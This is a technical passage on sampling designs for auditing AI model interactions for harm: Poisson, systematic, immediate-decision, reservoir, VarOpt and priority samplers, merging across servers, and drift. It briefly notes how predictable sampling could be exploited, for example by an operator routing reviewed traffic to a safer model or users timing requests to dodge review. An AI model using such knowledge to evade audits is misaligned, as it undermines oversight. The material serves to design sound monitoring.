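Poisson sampling is the simplest way to decide immediately whether to select an interaction. For each interaction, the system draws a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the interaction if the number is below the inclusion probability π. The system doesn't need to store earlier decisions, so many servers can each sample their own traffic without communicating. Poisson sampling also works when the number of future interactions is unknown. *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) calls a design with this property *online*.

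The drawback is that the sample size is random and exceeds 1,063 on about one day in forty. An excess of one standard deviation, or 32 interactions, takes one reviewer about an hour and a half to review. The easiest solution is to review the excess the next morning. This doesn't change the estimate, because π depends on how interactions are selected, not on when they are reviewed. If the operator has to delete everything at midnight, the auditor can lower the expected number of selections to 935. The count then exceeds 1,000 on only about one day in sixty, and the standard error of the near-optimal allocation rises from 48 to 50 per 100,000.

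### Systematic sampling

*Systematic sampling*, which William Madow extended to unequal probabilities in 1949, fixes the sample size. At the start of the day, the sampler draws one random number u between 0 and 1. It then keeps a running total of the inclusion probabilities and selects each interaction that takes the total past u, u + 1, u + 2 and so on. An interaction with a π of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the total, so it has a 0.3 chance of passing one of these points. If the probabilities add up to 1,000, the sampler selects exactly 1,000 interactions.

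But that one random number determines the whole sample. If π is 1/1,000 for every interaction, the sampler takes every thousandth one, so anyone who learns of one selection can work out the others. *A general stream sampling design* (Panahbehagh, Jauslin and Tillé, 2023) objects that sampling used for checking should not be predictable. If an outside auditor used systematic sampling, for example, a dishonest operator could send the interactions due for review to a more cautious model.

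Systematic sampling can also fail badly when no one is dishonest. Suppose 1,000 of the day's million interactions were harmful and came exactly 1,000 apart, perhaps from an automated client. The sample would then contain no harmful interactions for 999 of the 1,000 possible starting points, and only harmful interactions for the other. Chauvet (2012), in *On a characterization of ordered pivotal sampling*, proves that with equal probabilities the variance can be about n times that of a simple random sample, which is a factor of 1,001 in this example. Such an exact cycle is unlikely, as Chauvet acknowledges, but an auditor can avoid the risk altogether with little downside.

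### Immediate decision sampling

Panahbehagh, Jauslin and Tillé (*Stream Sampling with Immediate Decision*, 2021) keep the fixed sample size but draw a new random number for every interaction. Their method divides the stream into *windows* that each close when the inclusion probabilities inside add up to one. When an interaction takes the running total past a whole number, part of its π belongs to one window and the rest to the next.

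The aim is to have selected ℓ interactions by the end of window ℓ. At any point in that window, the sampler has selected either ℓ − 1 interactions, in which case it is one short, or ℓ, in which case it is on target. Let f be the fraction of the window that earlier interactions have used up. The chance of selecting the next interaction is then as follows:

- If it lies wholly inside the window, the chance is π/(1 − f) when the sampler is one short and 0 when it is on target.
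- If it straddles the border, the chance is 1 when the sampler is one short and [π − (1 − f)]/f when it is on target.

The table applies these rules to five interactions whose inclusion probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Interaction | π | Running total | Probability that the sampler is one short | Chance of selection if one short | Chance if on target | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
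| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.286 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The third interaction takes the running total from 0.7 to 1.2, so 0.3 of its probability falls in the first window and 0.2 in the second. If the sampler has selected neither of the first two interactions, which happens with probability 0.3, it takes the third for certain. If it has selected one of them, it takes the third with probability 0.2/0.7. The third interaction's overall chance of selection is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2/0.7 = 0.5, as required.

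The sampler then has a 0.2 probability of entering the second window with two selections, the third interaction and an earlier one. Otherwise it enters with one selection, and it takes the fourth interaction in three-quarters of those cases and the fifth in the rest. Every interaction's overall chance of selection equals its π, and the sampler always selects exactly two.

The system has to store only the running total and the number of selections so far. Panahbehagh and colleagues reduce the rules to a single inequality for each interaction and prove that the method produces the same samples, with the same probabilities, as Deville's systematic sampling, which Jean-Claude Deville published in 1998. *Properties of Chromy's sampling procedure* (Chauvet, 2019) shows that a sampler James Chromy proposed in 1979 is also equivalent. The *ordered pivotal method* is equivalent too. It compares interactions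 two at a time, drops one at random and passes its probability to the other. The pivotal method may leave an early interaction undecided for a long time, whereas Chromy's sampler decides at once.

In all these versions, the number of interactions selected so far always differs from the running total of π by less than one. If the inclusion probabilities of the morning's interactions add up to 430.6, reviewers have received 430 or 431 of them by noon.

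The sample size is fixed only within a single stream. If fifty servers each run their own sampler, each server's count is the sum of its inclusion probabilities, rounded up or down, with a standard deviation of at most one half. The standard deviation of the total is at most about 3.5, far below the 32 under Poisson sampling.

The system should record each interaction's original π, not the chance the rules gave it at the moment of decision. Suppose the second interaction in the example is harmful. If the system recorded 0.5 for it, it would add 1/0.5 = 2 to the estimate with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.6. With the correct π of 0.3, it would add 1/0.3 with probability 0.3, for an average of 1.

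Immediate decision sampling is much harder to predict than systematic sampling. With equal probabilities on the example day, systematic sampling has 1,000 possible samples and immediate decision sampling has 1,000 to the power of 1,000. But after selecting an interaction, the sampler cannot select another until the window closes, on average about 43 seconds later, so anyone who saw a selection would know that the next few interactions were safe from review. Selections should therefore be hidden from anyone who could exploit them. *Attack-tolerant Unequal Probability Sampling Methods over Sliding Window for Distributed Streams* generalises the pivotal method with a setting for how evenly the sample is spread, partly to make selections less predictable to a malicious adversary. Under Poisson sampling, past selections give no information about future ones.

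### Windows of size two

Two interactions that lie wholly inside the same window can never both be in the sample. In the example, this applies to interactions 1 and 2 and to interactions 4 and 5. Each such pair has a joint inclusion probability of zero, so no unbiased estimate of the variance exists.

Suppose interactions 1 and 2 are the only harmful ones. The Poisson formula gives a variance of (1/0.4 − 1) + (1/0.3 − 1) = 3.83. Under immediate decision sampling, the sample can never contain both, so the general formula, which uses joint inclusion probabilities, subtracts 2 and gives 1.83. An auditor can't know to subtract 2 without knowing that both interactions were harmful, and no sample can reveal this because none contains both. The auditor can still use the Poisson formula as a cautious substitute, because Chauvet's 2019 results imply that no pair is selected together more often than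 under independent selection.

Chromy's own remedy was to treat the list as a loop and start at a random point, which gives every pair a positive chance of being sampled together. SAS statistical software uses this version by default. The method needs the complete list before starting, so it can't be used on a stream.

Panahbehagh and colleagues instead enlarge the windows. A window of size two closes when its inclusion probabilities add up to two, and the sampler then selects two interactions from it. The five interactions in the example add up to exactly two, so they form a single window. The sampler goes through them in order and, after each decision, adjusts the probabilities of the rest:

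1. It selects interaction 1 with probability 0.4.
2. If it rejects interaction 1, it still has to select two of the other four, whose probabilities add up to 1.6. It multiplies each of them by 2/1.6 = 1.25, so that interaction 2 now has a chance of 0.375.
3. If it selects interaction 1, it lowers the other probabilities just enough to keep the averages right. Interaction 2 needs an overall chance of 0.3, and the previous case supplies 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.225. The remaining 0.075 has to come from the 0.4 of cases in which interaction 1 is selected, so interaction 2 gets a chance of 0.075/0.4 = 0.1875.

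The probability of selecting both interactions 1 and 2 is therefore 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.075. The table lists the joint inclusion probabilities of all ten pairs, calculated in the same way, alongside those of the other samplers.

| Pair | Poisson | Systematic | Immediate decision | Window of size two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.120 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.114 | 0.125 |
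| 1 and 4 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.150 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.180 | 0.300 | 0.161 | 0.104 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.035 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.225 | 0.260 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.029 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.120 | 0 | 0 | 0.087 |

Each of the five interactions has the same chance of selection under all four samplers. Only Poisson sampling and the window of size two give every pair some chance of being selected together, and of these, only the window of size two selects a fixed number of interactions.

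Larger windows delay the decision. On the example day, a window of size two contains about 2,000 interactions and takes about three minutes to fill. The operator has to keep all of them until the window closes, which most operators could probably manage. The day will usually end partway through a window. *Sequential Unequal Probability Sampling For Stream Population* (Panahbehagh, Jauslin and Tillé, 2021) handles this by adding an imaginary unit whose π brings the total up to a whole number. If the sampler selects the imaginary unit, the auditor ignores it and reviews one fewer interaction.

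An unbiased variance estimate can still be poor. If the sample in the example consisted of interactions 3 and 5, both harmful, the standard unbiased formula would estimate the variance at −27, because it divides by their small joint probability of 0.029. For an audit of rare harm, the repair may not be worth the delay, because the Poisson formula is accurate enough. Each pair of harmful interactions in the same window of size one lowers the variance by 2, out of a total of about 232,000 under the near-optimal allocation, so even several hundred such pairs would barely change it.

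### Keeping to the budget when the day's volume is unknown

A fixed-size sampler selects a number of interactions equal to the sum of their inclusion probabilities. This number matches the review budget only if the sum does, and the operator cannot know the sum in advance because it depends on how many interactions arrive and on their scores. If 1,200,000 interactions arrive instead of the expected 1,000,000, in the same mix, immediate decision sampling selects exactly 1,200 instead of the planned 1,000. Even a 10% forecast error changes the number of selections by 100, about three times the standard deviation that Poisson sampling adds, so accurate pacing matters more than the choice between immediate decision sampling and Poisson sampling.

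The operator can start from a forecast, such as the volume on the same day of the previous week, and correct π as the day goes on. *Sequential Spatially Balanced Sampling* (2021) notes that inclusion probabilities can be set during the stream so as to reach a fixed sample size. A simple rule is to multiply all the planned probabilities by

reviews remaining / selections expected from the remaining traffic at the planned probabilities.

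Suppose that 600,000 interactions have arrived by noon instead of 500,000. The sampler has selected about 600 of them, which leaves 400 reviews. If the operator now expects another 600,000 interactions, the planned probabilities would produce 600 more selections. To stay within the 400 remaining reviews, the operator multiplies those probabilities by two-thirds. A low-score interaction then has a π of 1/2,280 instead of 1/1,520.

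This correction loses very little precision. With a perfect forecast, the operator would have multiplied every π by 5/6 from midnight. If harm is spread evenly over the day, correcting only at noon gives a variance about 4% higher than a perfect forecast would, and a standard error about 2% higher. A surge late in the evening reduces precision more. Suppose the first 980,000 interactions arrive as expected and use 980 reviews, and then 220,000 arrive in the last two hours instead of 20,000. The operator has only 20 reviews left for these, so it must divide the planned probabilities by eleven. The variance is then about 2.4 times what it would have been with a perfect forecast. An operator that expects such surges should keep some reviews in reserve or pay for overtime.

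Each correction may use only what was known before the interaction arrived. Ting warns that adapting the sampling probabilities generally makes the selections depend on one another, which makes it hard to ensure an estimator is unbiased. Under Poisson sampling, the estimate stays unbiased whether π depends on past labels, as in Gao and colleagues' result, or on past traffic and selections.

Immediate decision sampling leaves less freedom to correct π, because its decisions already depend on earlier selections. Suppose the first interaction has a π of 0.5, and the operator gives the second a π of 0.9 if the first was selected and 0.5 if it was not. By the rules above, the sampler takes the second interaction with probability 0.8 if the first was selected and with certainty if it was not. Since a selected interaction counts 1/π times, the second counts, on average, 0.5 × 0.8/0.9 + 0.5 × 1/0.5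 = 1.44 times instead of once. With this sampler, the operator should therefore correct π using only the volume and scores of past traffic, which do not depend on what was selected. This restriction does little harm, since the number of selections always stays within one of the running total of π.

### What goes wrong when selection stops early

Without pacing, a sampler could select at the planned rate until it has chosen as many interactions as the reviewers can handle, and then stop. Every later interaction would have a π of zero, whatever the system records. On the day with 1,200,000 interactions, steady traffic would bring the sampler to that limit at about 8 p.m., and nobody would review any of the last 200,000. If harm were spread evenly, the day's true rate would still be 77 per 100,000, but the estimate would average 64. If the rate after 8 p.m. were three times the earlier rate,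 the day's true rate would rise to 103, and the estimate would still average 64.

Dividing by the 1,000,000 interactions that arrived before 8 p.m. gives a valid rate for that part of the day, but not for the evening, when the users and their requests may well be different. A user who knew that reviews usually ran out by the evening could also wait until then to avoid review.

Stopping at the thousandth selection does much less damage if the forecast is right. Under Poisson sampling, it loses about 13 selections a day on average and makes the estimate about 1% too low. But the lost selections all come from the end of the day, and the last interaction has only about half its recorded chance of review. Limiting the length of the review queue does more harm if the system discards selected interactions whenever the queue is full, because it discards them mainly at the busiest times.

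If the sampler selects more interactions than reviewers can read, the auditor can discard some at random. Suppose that reviewers have read 900 selected interactions by midnight and 300 more are waiting, but they can read only 100 of those. The auditor draws 100 of the 300 at random and divides the recorded π of each by three. The estimate remains unbiased, and its standard error is about 12% higher than with a perfect forecast. The draw has to be random because nobody can calculate the inclusion probabilities if reviewers choose which 100 to read.

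## Reservoir samplers that hold a fixed number of interactions

A reservoir sampler doesn't require a forecast of the day's traffic. It holds exactly as many interactions as reviewers can read and replaces some of them as new ones arrive. At any moment, the reservoir is a valid sample of everything that has arrived so far that day. The drawback is that any interaction in it can still be replaced until the day ends.

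### The uniform reservoir

The simplest reservoir sampler gives every interaction the same inclusion probability. With a capacity of 1,000, the sampler stores the first 1,000 interactions. After that, interaction number i enters the reservoir with probability 1,000/i and replaces a randomly chosen member.

After i arrivals, every interaction so far has an inclusion probability of 1,000/i. Suppose the probability was 1,000/(i − 1) just before the latest arrival. That arrival replaces any given member of the reservoir with probability (1,000/i) × (1/1,000) = 1/i, so each member stays with probability (i − 1)/i. Multiplying 1,000/(i − 1) by (i − 1)/i gives 1,000/i. When the day ends, every interaction has a π of 1,000/N, whatever N turns out to be.

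If 1,200,000 interactions arrive instead of 1,000,000, the reservoir still holds 1,000 and every inclusion probability π is 1/1,200. A surge in the last two hours more than doubled the variance when the operator had to pace selection. With a reservoir, the surge lowers every π by the same factor, so its timing does not increase the variance.

The auditor has to use this final π. If the system instead recorded the probability at entry, 1,000/i, a harmful interaction at position i would count i/N times on average rather than once. If harm were spread evenly over the day, the estimated rate would average about half the true rate.

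### Chao's method and VarOpt

To favour risky interactions, the operator gives each one a weight w on arrival, proportional to the inclusion probability it should have. M. T. Chao published a reservoir method for this in 1982, and Tillé called it in 2019 the only one that really satisfies prescribed inclusion probabilities. The probabilities are

π = min(1, w/τ),

where the threshold τ is the value that makes them add up to the capacity n. As traffic arrives, τ rises and every π below one falls.

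Chao's own procedure recalculates the inclusion probabilities from all the weights at each arrival. Cohen, Duffield and colleagues (2008), in *Stream sampling for variance-optimal estimation of subset sums*, found a way to draw exactly the same samples using only what is in the reservoir. Their method, VarOpt, stores an adjusted weight for each member, which is its own weight or τ, whichever is larger. When a new interaction arrives, VarOpt takes four steps:

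1. It adds the newcomer to the reservoir, which makes n + 1 candidates.
2. It finds the new τ, at which min(1, adjusted weight/τ) adds up to n over the candidates.
3. It drops exactly one candidate, choosing each with probability 1 − min(1, adjusted weight/τ). These probabilities add up to one.
4. It raises the adjusted weight of every remaining candidate below τ to τ.

If a reservoir has room for three interactions and five arrive with weights 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the first three fill it. When the fourth arrives, there are four equally weighted candidates for three places, so the threshold τ is 4/3 and each candidate's inclusion probability π is 0.75. The sampler drops one of the four at random and gives each of the others an adjusted weight of 4/3. These adjusted weights add up to 4, the total weight of all four interactions, so the sampler doesn't need to keep a record of the one it dropped.

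The fifth interaction is heavy enough to be certain to stay. That leaves two places for three candidates, each with an adjusted weight of 4/3. Since 3 × (4/3)/τ has to equal 2, τ rises to 2, and each of the three stays with probability (4/3)/2 = 2/3. Each light interaction now has a π of 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, which equals w/τ, and the heavy one has a π of 1. The five probabilities add up to three. As more interactions arrive, the heavy one would remain certain to stay until the total weight passed 18.

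On the example day, the operator could weight each interaction by its band's standard deviation from Neyman's formula (0.218, 0.0447 or 0.01). The weights add up to about 15,200, so τ ends the day at 15.2. The inclusion probabilities are 1/70, 1/340 and 1/1,520, the same as in the near-optimal allocation. The system has to store the original weight of each interaction in the reservoir so that it can calculate π from the final τ at midnight. This takes little computing. Cohen and colleagues report that sampling 1,000 items from a stream of 10,000,000 took only 7% longer than reading the stream.

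*Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (Efraimidis, 2010) includes a short sketch of Chao's method that gives the wrong probability for admitting a new item. The sketch uses the item's weight divided by the total weight so far. The correct probability is n times that, where n is the reservoir's capacity, provided no item is heavy enough to be certain of selection. With equal weights and a capacity of 1,000, code copied from the sketch would admit only about seven interactions after the first thousand, so more than 99% of the sample would come from the first minute and a half after midnight.

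Under VarOpt, two interactions are never more likely to be sampled together than under independent selection. In the five-interaction example, a given pair of light interactions has a joint inclusion probability of 1/6, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under independent selection. The Poisson variance formula is therefore a conservative substitute here too. *Exponential inequalities for sampling designs* (2020) proves that Chao's procedure has a stronger property, negative association, which can be used to bound the chance of a large error.

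### What VarOpt optimises

VarOpt is short for "variance-optimal". Cohen and colleagues designed it to estimate the total weight of any subset of items, so the variance it minimises is that of these estimates, not that of a harm rate. The sampler knows every weight, and the analyst picks the subset later. Their main application is Internet traffic. Once analysts discovered that the Slammer worm sent 404-byte packets to port 1434, they could study it by picking out the matching records from samples already collected. Among unbiased methods that keep n items, including those that see the whole stream in advance, VarOpt has the lowest possible variance averaged over all subsets of any given size.

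A harm audit counts interactions, and a count is a sum of weights only if every weight is 1. With equal weights, VarOpt is the uniform reservoir, which has a standard error of 88 per 100,000 on the example day. That is the lowest possible average over all sets of 770 interactions. But most such sets lie almost entirely outside the high-score band, whereas 500 of the 770 harmful interactions are in it. The near-optimal weights therefore give a higher standard error than equal weights on a typical set of 770, at 104, but a much lower one on the harmful set, at 48.

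Cohen and colleagues also consider outcomes that become known only for sampled items, as in an audit, where the weight is a prediction of the outcome. They show that VarOpt is the best choice if each outcome equals its weight times a random factor with the same distribution for every item. Harm does not meet this condition. If the weight is the probability of harm, the factor is either 0 or 20 for an interaction with a 5% chance of being harmful, and either 0 or 10,000 for one with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Using the probability of harm as the weight would reproduce the proportional allocation, which is no better than a uniform sample. VarOpt is a good way to carry out an allocation, but the weights still have to come from the square-root rule.

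### Drawing probabilities and inclusion probabilities

The method of Efraimidis and Spirakis is a popular alternative. For each interaction, the system draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates a key, −ln(U)/w, where w is the interaction's weight. The reservoir holds the n interactions with the smallest keys. Interactions with larger weights tend to get smaller keys. No interaction's key depends on any other, so the code is very short.

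This produces the same samples as drawing interactions one at a time, where each draw picks among the remaining interactions in proportion to their weights. The weights therefore set the *drawing probabilities*, the chances at each draw. The inclusion probabilities are not proportional to the weights.

Suppose the sampler draws two of three interactions, one at a time, with weights 1, 1 and 2. It draws the heavy interaction first with probability 2/4. If it draws a light one first, it draws the heavy one second with probability 2/3. The heavy interaction's inclusion probability is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.833. The three inclusion probabilities must sum to 2, so each light interaction has an inclusion probability of 0.583. Inclusion probabilities proportional to the weights would be 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

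Dividing by the proportional values would bias the estimate. On average, a harmful light interaction would count 0.583/0.5 = 1.17 times, while the heavy one, if harmful, would count 0.833 times. *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement* proves that inclusion probabilities are always more even than drawing probabilities, so the error goes in the same direction in general. A useful risk score puts much of the harm among the heavy interactions, so the estimated harm rate will usually be too low.

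Tillé traces the distinction between drawing probabilities and inclusion probabilities to a 1953 paper by Yates and Grundy, and notes that most publications on weighted sampling still use drawing probabilities. R's standard sampling function does too. In *Enhancing sample.int for unequal probability sampling*, Dicko and Lumley used it 10,000 times to pick four of twelve items with weights from 1 to 12. If inclusion were proportional to weight, the heaviest item would be in 61.5% of samples and the lightest in 5.1%, but they appeared in 56.1% and 5.9%. *Another way to not sample without replacement* (2024) compares R's function with the Efraimidis–Spirakis method and finds practically the same inclusion rates. It adds that Efraimidis and Spirakis described their method correctly and that others misread the description.

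The error is small when the sample is a small part of the stream. On the example day, no interaction has an inclusion probability above about 1/70, and using proportional values would make the estimated harm rate too low by less than half a percent. The error matters for a small service with its own reservoir. Suppose 5,000 interactions arrive, 500 with weight 5 and 4,500 with weight 1, and the reservoir holds 1,000. The proportional values are 0.714 for the heavier group and 0.143 for the lighter one, but the true inclusion probabilities are about 0.577 and 0.158. If 80% of the harm is in the heavier group, using the proportional values makes the estimated harm rate 13% too low on average.

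An easy correction is to store a threshold t from the keys and use 1 − exp(−wt) as the inclusion probability, which is the chance that an interaction of weight w gets a key below t. In the small service, t is about 0.172, and the formula gives the two true values. Dobi and colleagues use this approximation at Pinterest, where the sampler chooses from tens of millions of content units a day.

The correction gives an exactly unbiased estimate at any sample size if t is the (n + 1)th smallest key, as in *Multi-Objective Weighted Sampling* (2015). The sampler therefore has to remember one more key than it has places. If the keys of all the other interactions are held fixed, interaction i is in the sample exactly when its own key is below the nth smallest of the others. This happens with probability 1 − exp(−wt), where t is that nth smallest key. Whenever interaction i is in the sample, that key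 is also the (n + 1)th smallest overall. Dividing by the probability therefore gives an unbiased estimate whatever the other keys are, and so an unbiased estimate overall.

Dobi and colleagues instead store the nth smallest key, which belongs to an interaction in the sample. This inflates an estimated count by a factor of about n/(n − 1) when the sample is a small part of the stream. The excess is 0.1% with 1,000 reviews and 11% with ten. Most of it cancels in Pinterest's estimator, which divides one weighted sum by another.

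### Priority sampling and adaptive thresholds

*Sampling to estimate arbitrary subset sums* introduced *priority sampling*, which uses U/w as the key. The sampler again keeps the interactions with the n smallest keys and sets t to the next smallest key. By the same argument, dividing by min(1, wt) gives unbiased estimates. This is VarOpt's formula with 1/t in place of τ, but here the threshold depends on the random numbers as well as the weights.

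The contributions of different interactions to a priority sampling estimate are uncorrelated, so the variance estimate for Poisson sampling applies. Ting shows that it is unbiased here too.

VarOpt's one statistical advantage is that it estimates the total weight of the stream without error, which helps with large subsets. Cohen and colleagues compared the methods on 17,770 film titles from Netflix, weighted by their numbers of reviews, with samples of 1,000 titles. Priority sampling was practically as accurate as VarOpt for single titles but clearly less accurate for groups of titles released over several years. Harmful interactions are a tiny subset of the traffic, so on the example day VarOpt would lower the variance of the estimated harm rate by less than half a percent. Priority sampling is easier to program and check, so it is the better default for an audit of rare harm.

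Ting extends the idea to many other thresholds under the name *adaptive threshold sampling*. An auditor can treat the sample as if it had been drawn independently, given the threshold, as long as the threshold doesn't depend on where the sampled items' keys fall below it. For example, an auditor might limit the total length of the sampled conversations instead of their number, since long ones take longer to review. The sampler would go through the conversations in increasing order of key and stop at the first one that pushes the total over the limit. It would leave that conversation out and use its key as the threshold. This rule is valid because a sampled conversation's key could take any other value below the threshold without changing where the sampler stops. Ting warns against stopping instead once the estimated error is small enough, because the stopping point then depends on the order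 of the sampled keys.

### Does an audit need exact proportionality?

VarOpt and priority sampling give up proportionality when a weight is very large, because no inclusion probability can exceed one. Hentschel, Haas and Tian object in *Exact PPS Sampling with Bounded Sample Size* that this can change the make-up of a sample without warning. In their example, six items have weight 1, six have weight 4, and the target sample size is ten. Proportional probabilities that add up to ten would be 1/3 and 4/3, and the second is impossible. VarOpt takes all six heavy items and gives each light one an inclusion probability of 2/3, so a heavy item is only 1.5 times as likely to be sampled as a light one, instead of four times.

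EB-PPS keeps the ratio exact and lets the sample fall below its target size. In the example, heavy items have a π of 1 and light ones a π of 1/4, so the sample has 7.5 items on average. EB-PPS stores seven full items and one partial item, which it includes in the final sample with probability 1/2. Like the other reservoir methods, it works in one pass and never exceeds the target size.

Exact ratios are valuable when someone uses the sample without weights. Hentschel and colleagues trained classifiers for a task in which missing one class carried ten times the penalty of missing the other, and used those penalties as sampling weights. Nearest-neighbour classifiers had an average loss of 0.93 when trained on EB-PPS samples, which averaged 23.5 items, and 1.45 when trained on VarOpt samples of 50 items. An operator that wants to train a new harm classifier on the reviewed interactions might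 therefore find EB-PPS useful.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator requires only that every inclusion probability π be positive and known. Hentschel and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the extra items strictly lower the variance of such estimates. In their example, a harmful light item has π = 2/3 under VarOpt and π = 1/4 under EB-PPS, so it adds 1/(2/3) − 1 = 0.5 to the variance under VarOpt and 1/(1/4) − 1 = 3 under EB-PPS.

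When the weights come from an automated score, a single faulty weight can also sharply reduce the size of an EB-PPS sample. On the example day no weight is near the limit, so EB-PPS and VarOpt would have the same inclusion probabilities. If a classifier fault gave one interaction a weight of 152, ten times the final τ, VarOpt would be certain to include that interaction and would barely change the other probabilities. EB-PPS would have to lower all the others to keep inclusion probabilities exactly proportional to the weights, and reviewers would receive about 101 interactions instead of 1,000. An audit that estimates a rate should therefore cap π at one, as VarOpt does, and fill its budget.

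### Merging reservoirs from many servers

A large operator spreads its traffic over many servers, each of which can keep its own reservoir. The simplest way to combine the reservoirs is to take an equal number of interactions from each, but treating the result as one uniform sample can bias the auditor's estimates. Suppose one server handles 100,000 interactions and another 900,000, and the auditor takes 500 from each. The true inclusion probabilities are 1/200 and 1/1,800. Using 1/1,000 for all of them would overestimate harm on the small server by a factor of five and estimate harm on the large one at about half its true level.

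VarOpt avoids this by using the adjusted weights when it merges the samples. Each server keeps 1,000 interactions, and the operator runs VarOpt again on the combined 2,000. If every interaction had an original weight of 1, the adjusted weight is 100 for those from the small server and 900 for those from the large one. The second run sets τ to 1,000, so it keeps a tenth of the first group and nine-tenths of the second. Every interaction ends up with a π of 1/1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that the merged sample is a valid VarOpt sample of the whole stream, provided each server's reservoir is at least as large as the final one. Fifty servers would therefore have to store 50,000 interactions in total to produce a final sample of 1,000.

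Merging is even easier with key-based methods. Each server must keep its 1,001 smallest keys. The operator pools these keys, keeps the 1,000 smallest, and uses the next smallest as the threshold. *Communication-Efficient (Weighted) Reservoir Sampling from Fully Distributed Data Streams* (2019) covers the case in which many machines maintain one common sample and update it after every batch of traffic.

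*Investigating Methods for Weighted Reservoir Sampling with Replacement* (Meligrana, 2024) describes a reservoir in which the same interaction can fill several places. Each place holds a given interaction with a probability exactly proportional to its weight, so drawing probabilities can't be confused with inclusion probabilities. To merge reservoirs, the operator decides at random how many places each server fills, in proportion to the total weight of its traffic. This method produces some duplicates, but reviewers would see only one or two on the example day.

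### When membership becomes final

A reservoir works better when a computer processes the sample at the end of the day than when people review all day, because reviewing every interaction as it enters would far exceed the budget. In a uniform reservoir of size n, interaction i enters with probability n/i. Tillé adds up these probabilities over a stream of N interactions to get about n + n ln(N/n) entries. A reservoir of 1,000 and a stream of 1,000,000 would therefore require about 7,900 reviews. Around 60% of them would fall in the first hour after midnight, because the chance of entering drops from certainty at the start to about 2.4% by 1 a.m. and 0.1% by the end of the day. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar formula for weighted reservoirs when the interactions arrive in random order.

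The auditor can still use the 6,900 reviews of interactions that later drop out, since the probability of entry is also known, by treating everything that ever entered as a Poisson sample with π = n/i. But this sample is concentrated in the early hours. If harm were spread evenly over the example day, the standard error would be 62 per 100,000, compared with 31 for the same number of reviews spread uniformly.

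The team can start reviewing after the period ends. Storing 1,000 interactions until midnight is easy, and the team can read them the next day unless the operator has to delete everything at midnight. Shorter periods reduce the delay. An hourly reservoir with 42 places is final at the end of the hour, but the operator then has to decide how many places each hour gets.

Key-based samplers offer a better way to start reviewing early, because reviewers can tell from the keys which interactions are likely to stay. Suppose that 500,000 interactions have arrived by noon, all with equal weight. Under priority sampling, the 1,000 interactions in the reservoir have keys up to about 0.002, and the 400 with the smallest keys are below about 0.0008. If the day's total is 1,000,000, the final threshold will be about 0.001, so those 400 will all stay. Reviewers can read them during the morning and early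 afternoon, smallest key first. They would lose some of this work only if the day's traffic exceeded about 1,250,000 interactions. This plan again relies on a forecast, but a bad forecast now wastes a few reviews and leaves the estimate unbiased, as long as nobody changes the sampling in response to the early reviews.

### The samplers compared

In the table, n is the reservoir's capacity, N is the number of interactions in the period, and t is the smallest key left out of the reservoir.

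| Sampler | When the decision is final | Sample size | Inclusion probabilities | Joint inclusion probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | On arrival | Random | Exact | Product of the two π |
| Systematic | On arrival | Fixed | Exact | Zero for many pairs |
| Immediate decision | On arrival | Fixed | Exact | Zero for pairs wholly inside one window |
| Window of size two | When the window closes | Fixed | Exact | Positive in the worked example, and the sampler's rules give their values |
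| Uniform reservoir | End of period | Fixed | Exact, n/N for all | Just below the product |
| Chao and VarOpt | End of period | Fixed | Exact, min(1, w/τ) | At most the product |
| Efraimidis–Spirakis keys | End of period | Fixed | Not proportional to w; dividing by 1 − exp(−wt) is unbiased | Treat as independent, given t |
| Priority sampling | End of period | Fixed | Only approximately proportional to w; dividing by min(1, wt) is unbiased | Treat as independent, given t |
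| EB-PPS | End of period | At most n | Exact and always proportional to w | No simple formula |

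## Spreading the sample over time when behaviour drifts

An audit may run for months, and over that time the model, its users and the audit itself all change. The auditor then has to decide how to divide the reviews between periods and how to combine the results.

### Four kinds of drift

*Drift* is change over time. In an audit, it can affect the model's behaviour, its users' requests, the risk score or the labelling standard.

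A model's behaviour can drift even when the operator has not released a new version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which degraded the responses but did not make them harmful. The fault initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. A similar fault could disable a safeguard.

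User requests change over months and years. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) finds that writing often made up a third to a half of monthly conversations in 2023 and early 2024. Writing dominated less consistently from late 2024, as people increasingly raised personal and reflective topics. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds that population-level trends in Microsoft's Bing Copilot use reflect differences between people who started at different times, not changes in individual users.

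Requests also follow daily and weekly cycles. In *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026), students used the assistant Syntea most at around 11 a.m. and least between about 2 and 5 a.m. Tuesday was the busiest day. The topics people write about can vary with the time of day too. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020) studied a crisis text line staffed by human counsellors, where 28% of morning conversations and 22% of afternoon conversations involved suicidal ideation.

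A change in the mix of requests can raise the harm rate even if the model handles each type of request as before. Suppose the rate is 300 per 100,000 in personal conversations and 20 per 100,000 in all others. If the share of personal conversations rises from 20% to 40%, the overall rate rises from 76 to 132 per 100,000. An audit can measure that rise, but the auditor needs separate rates for each type of request to explain it.

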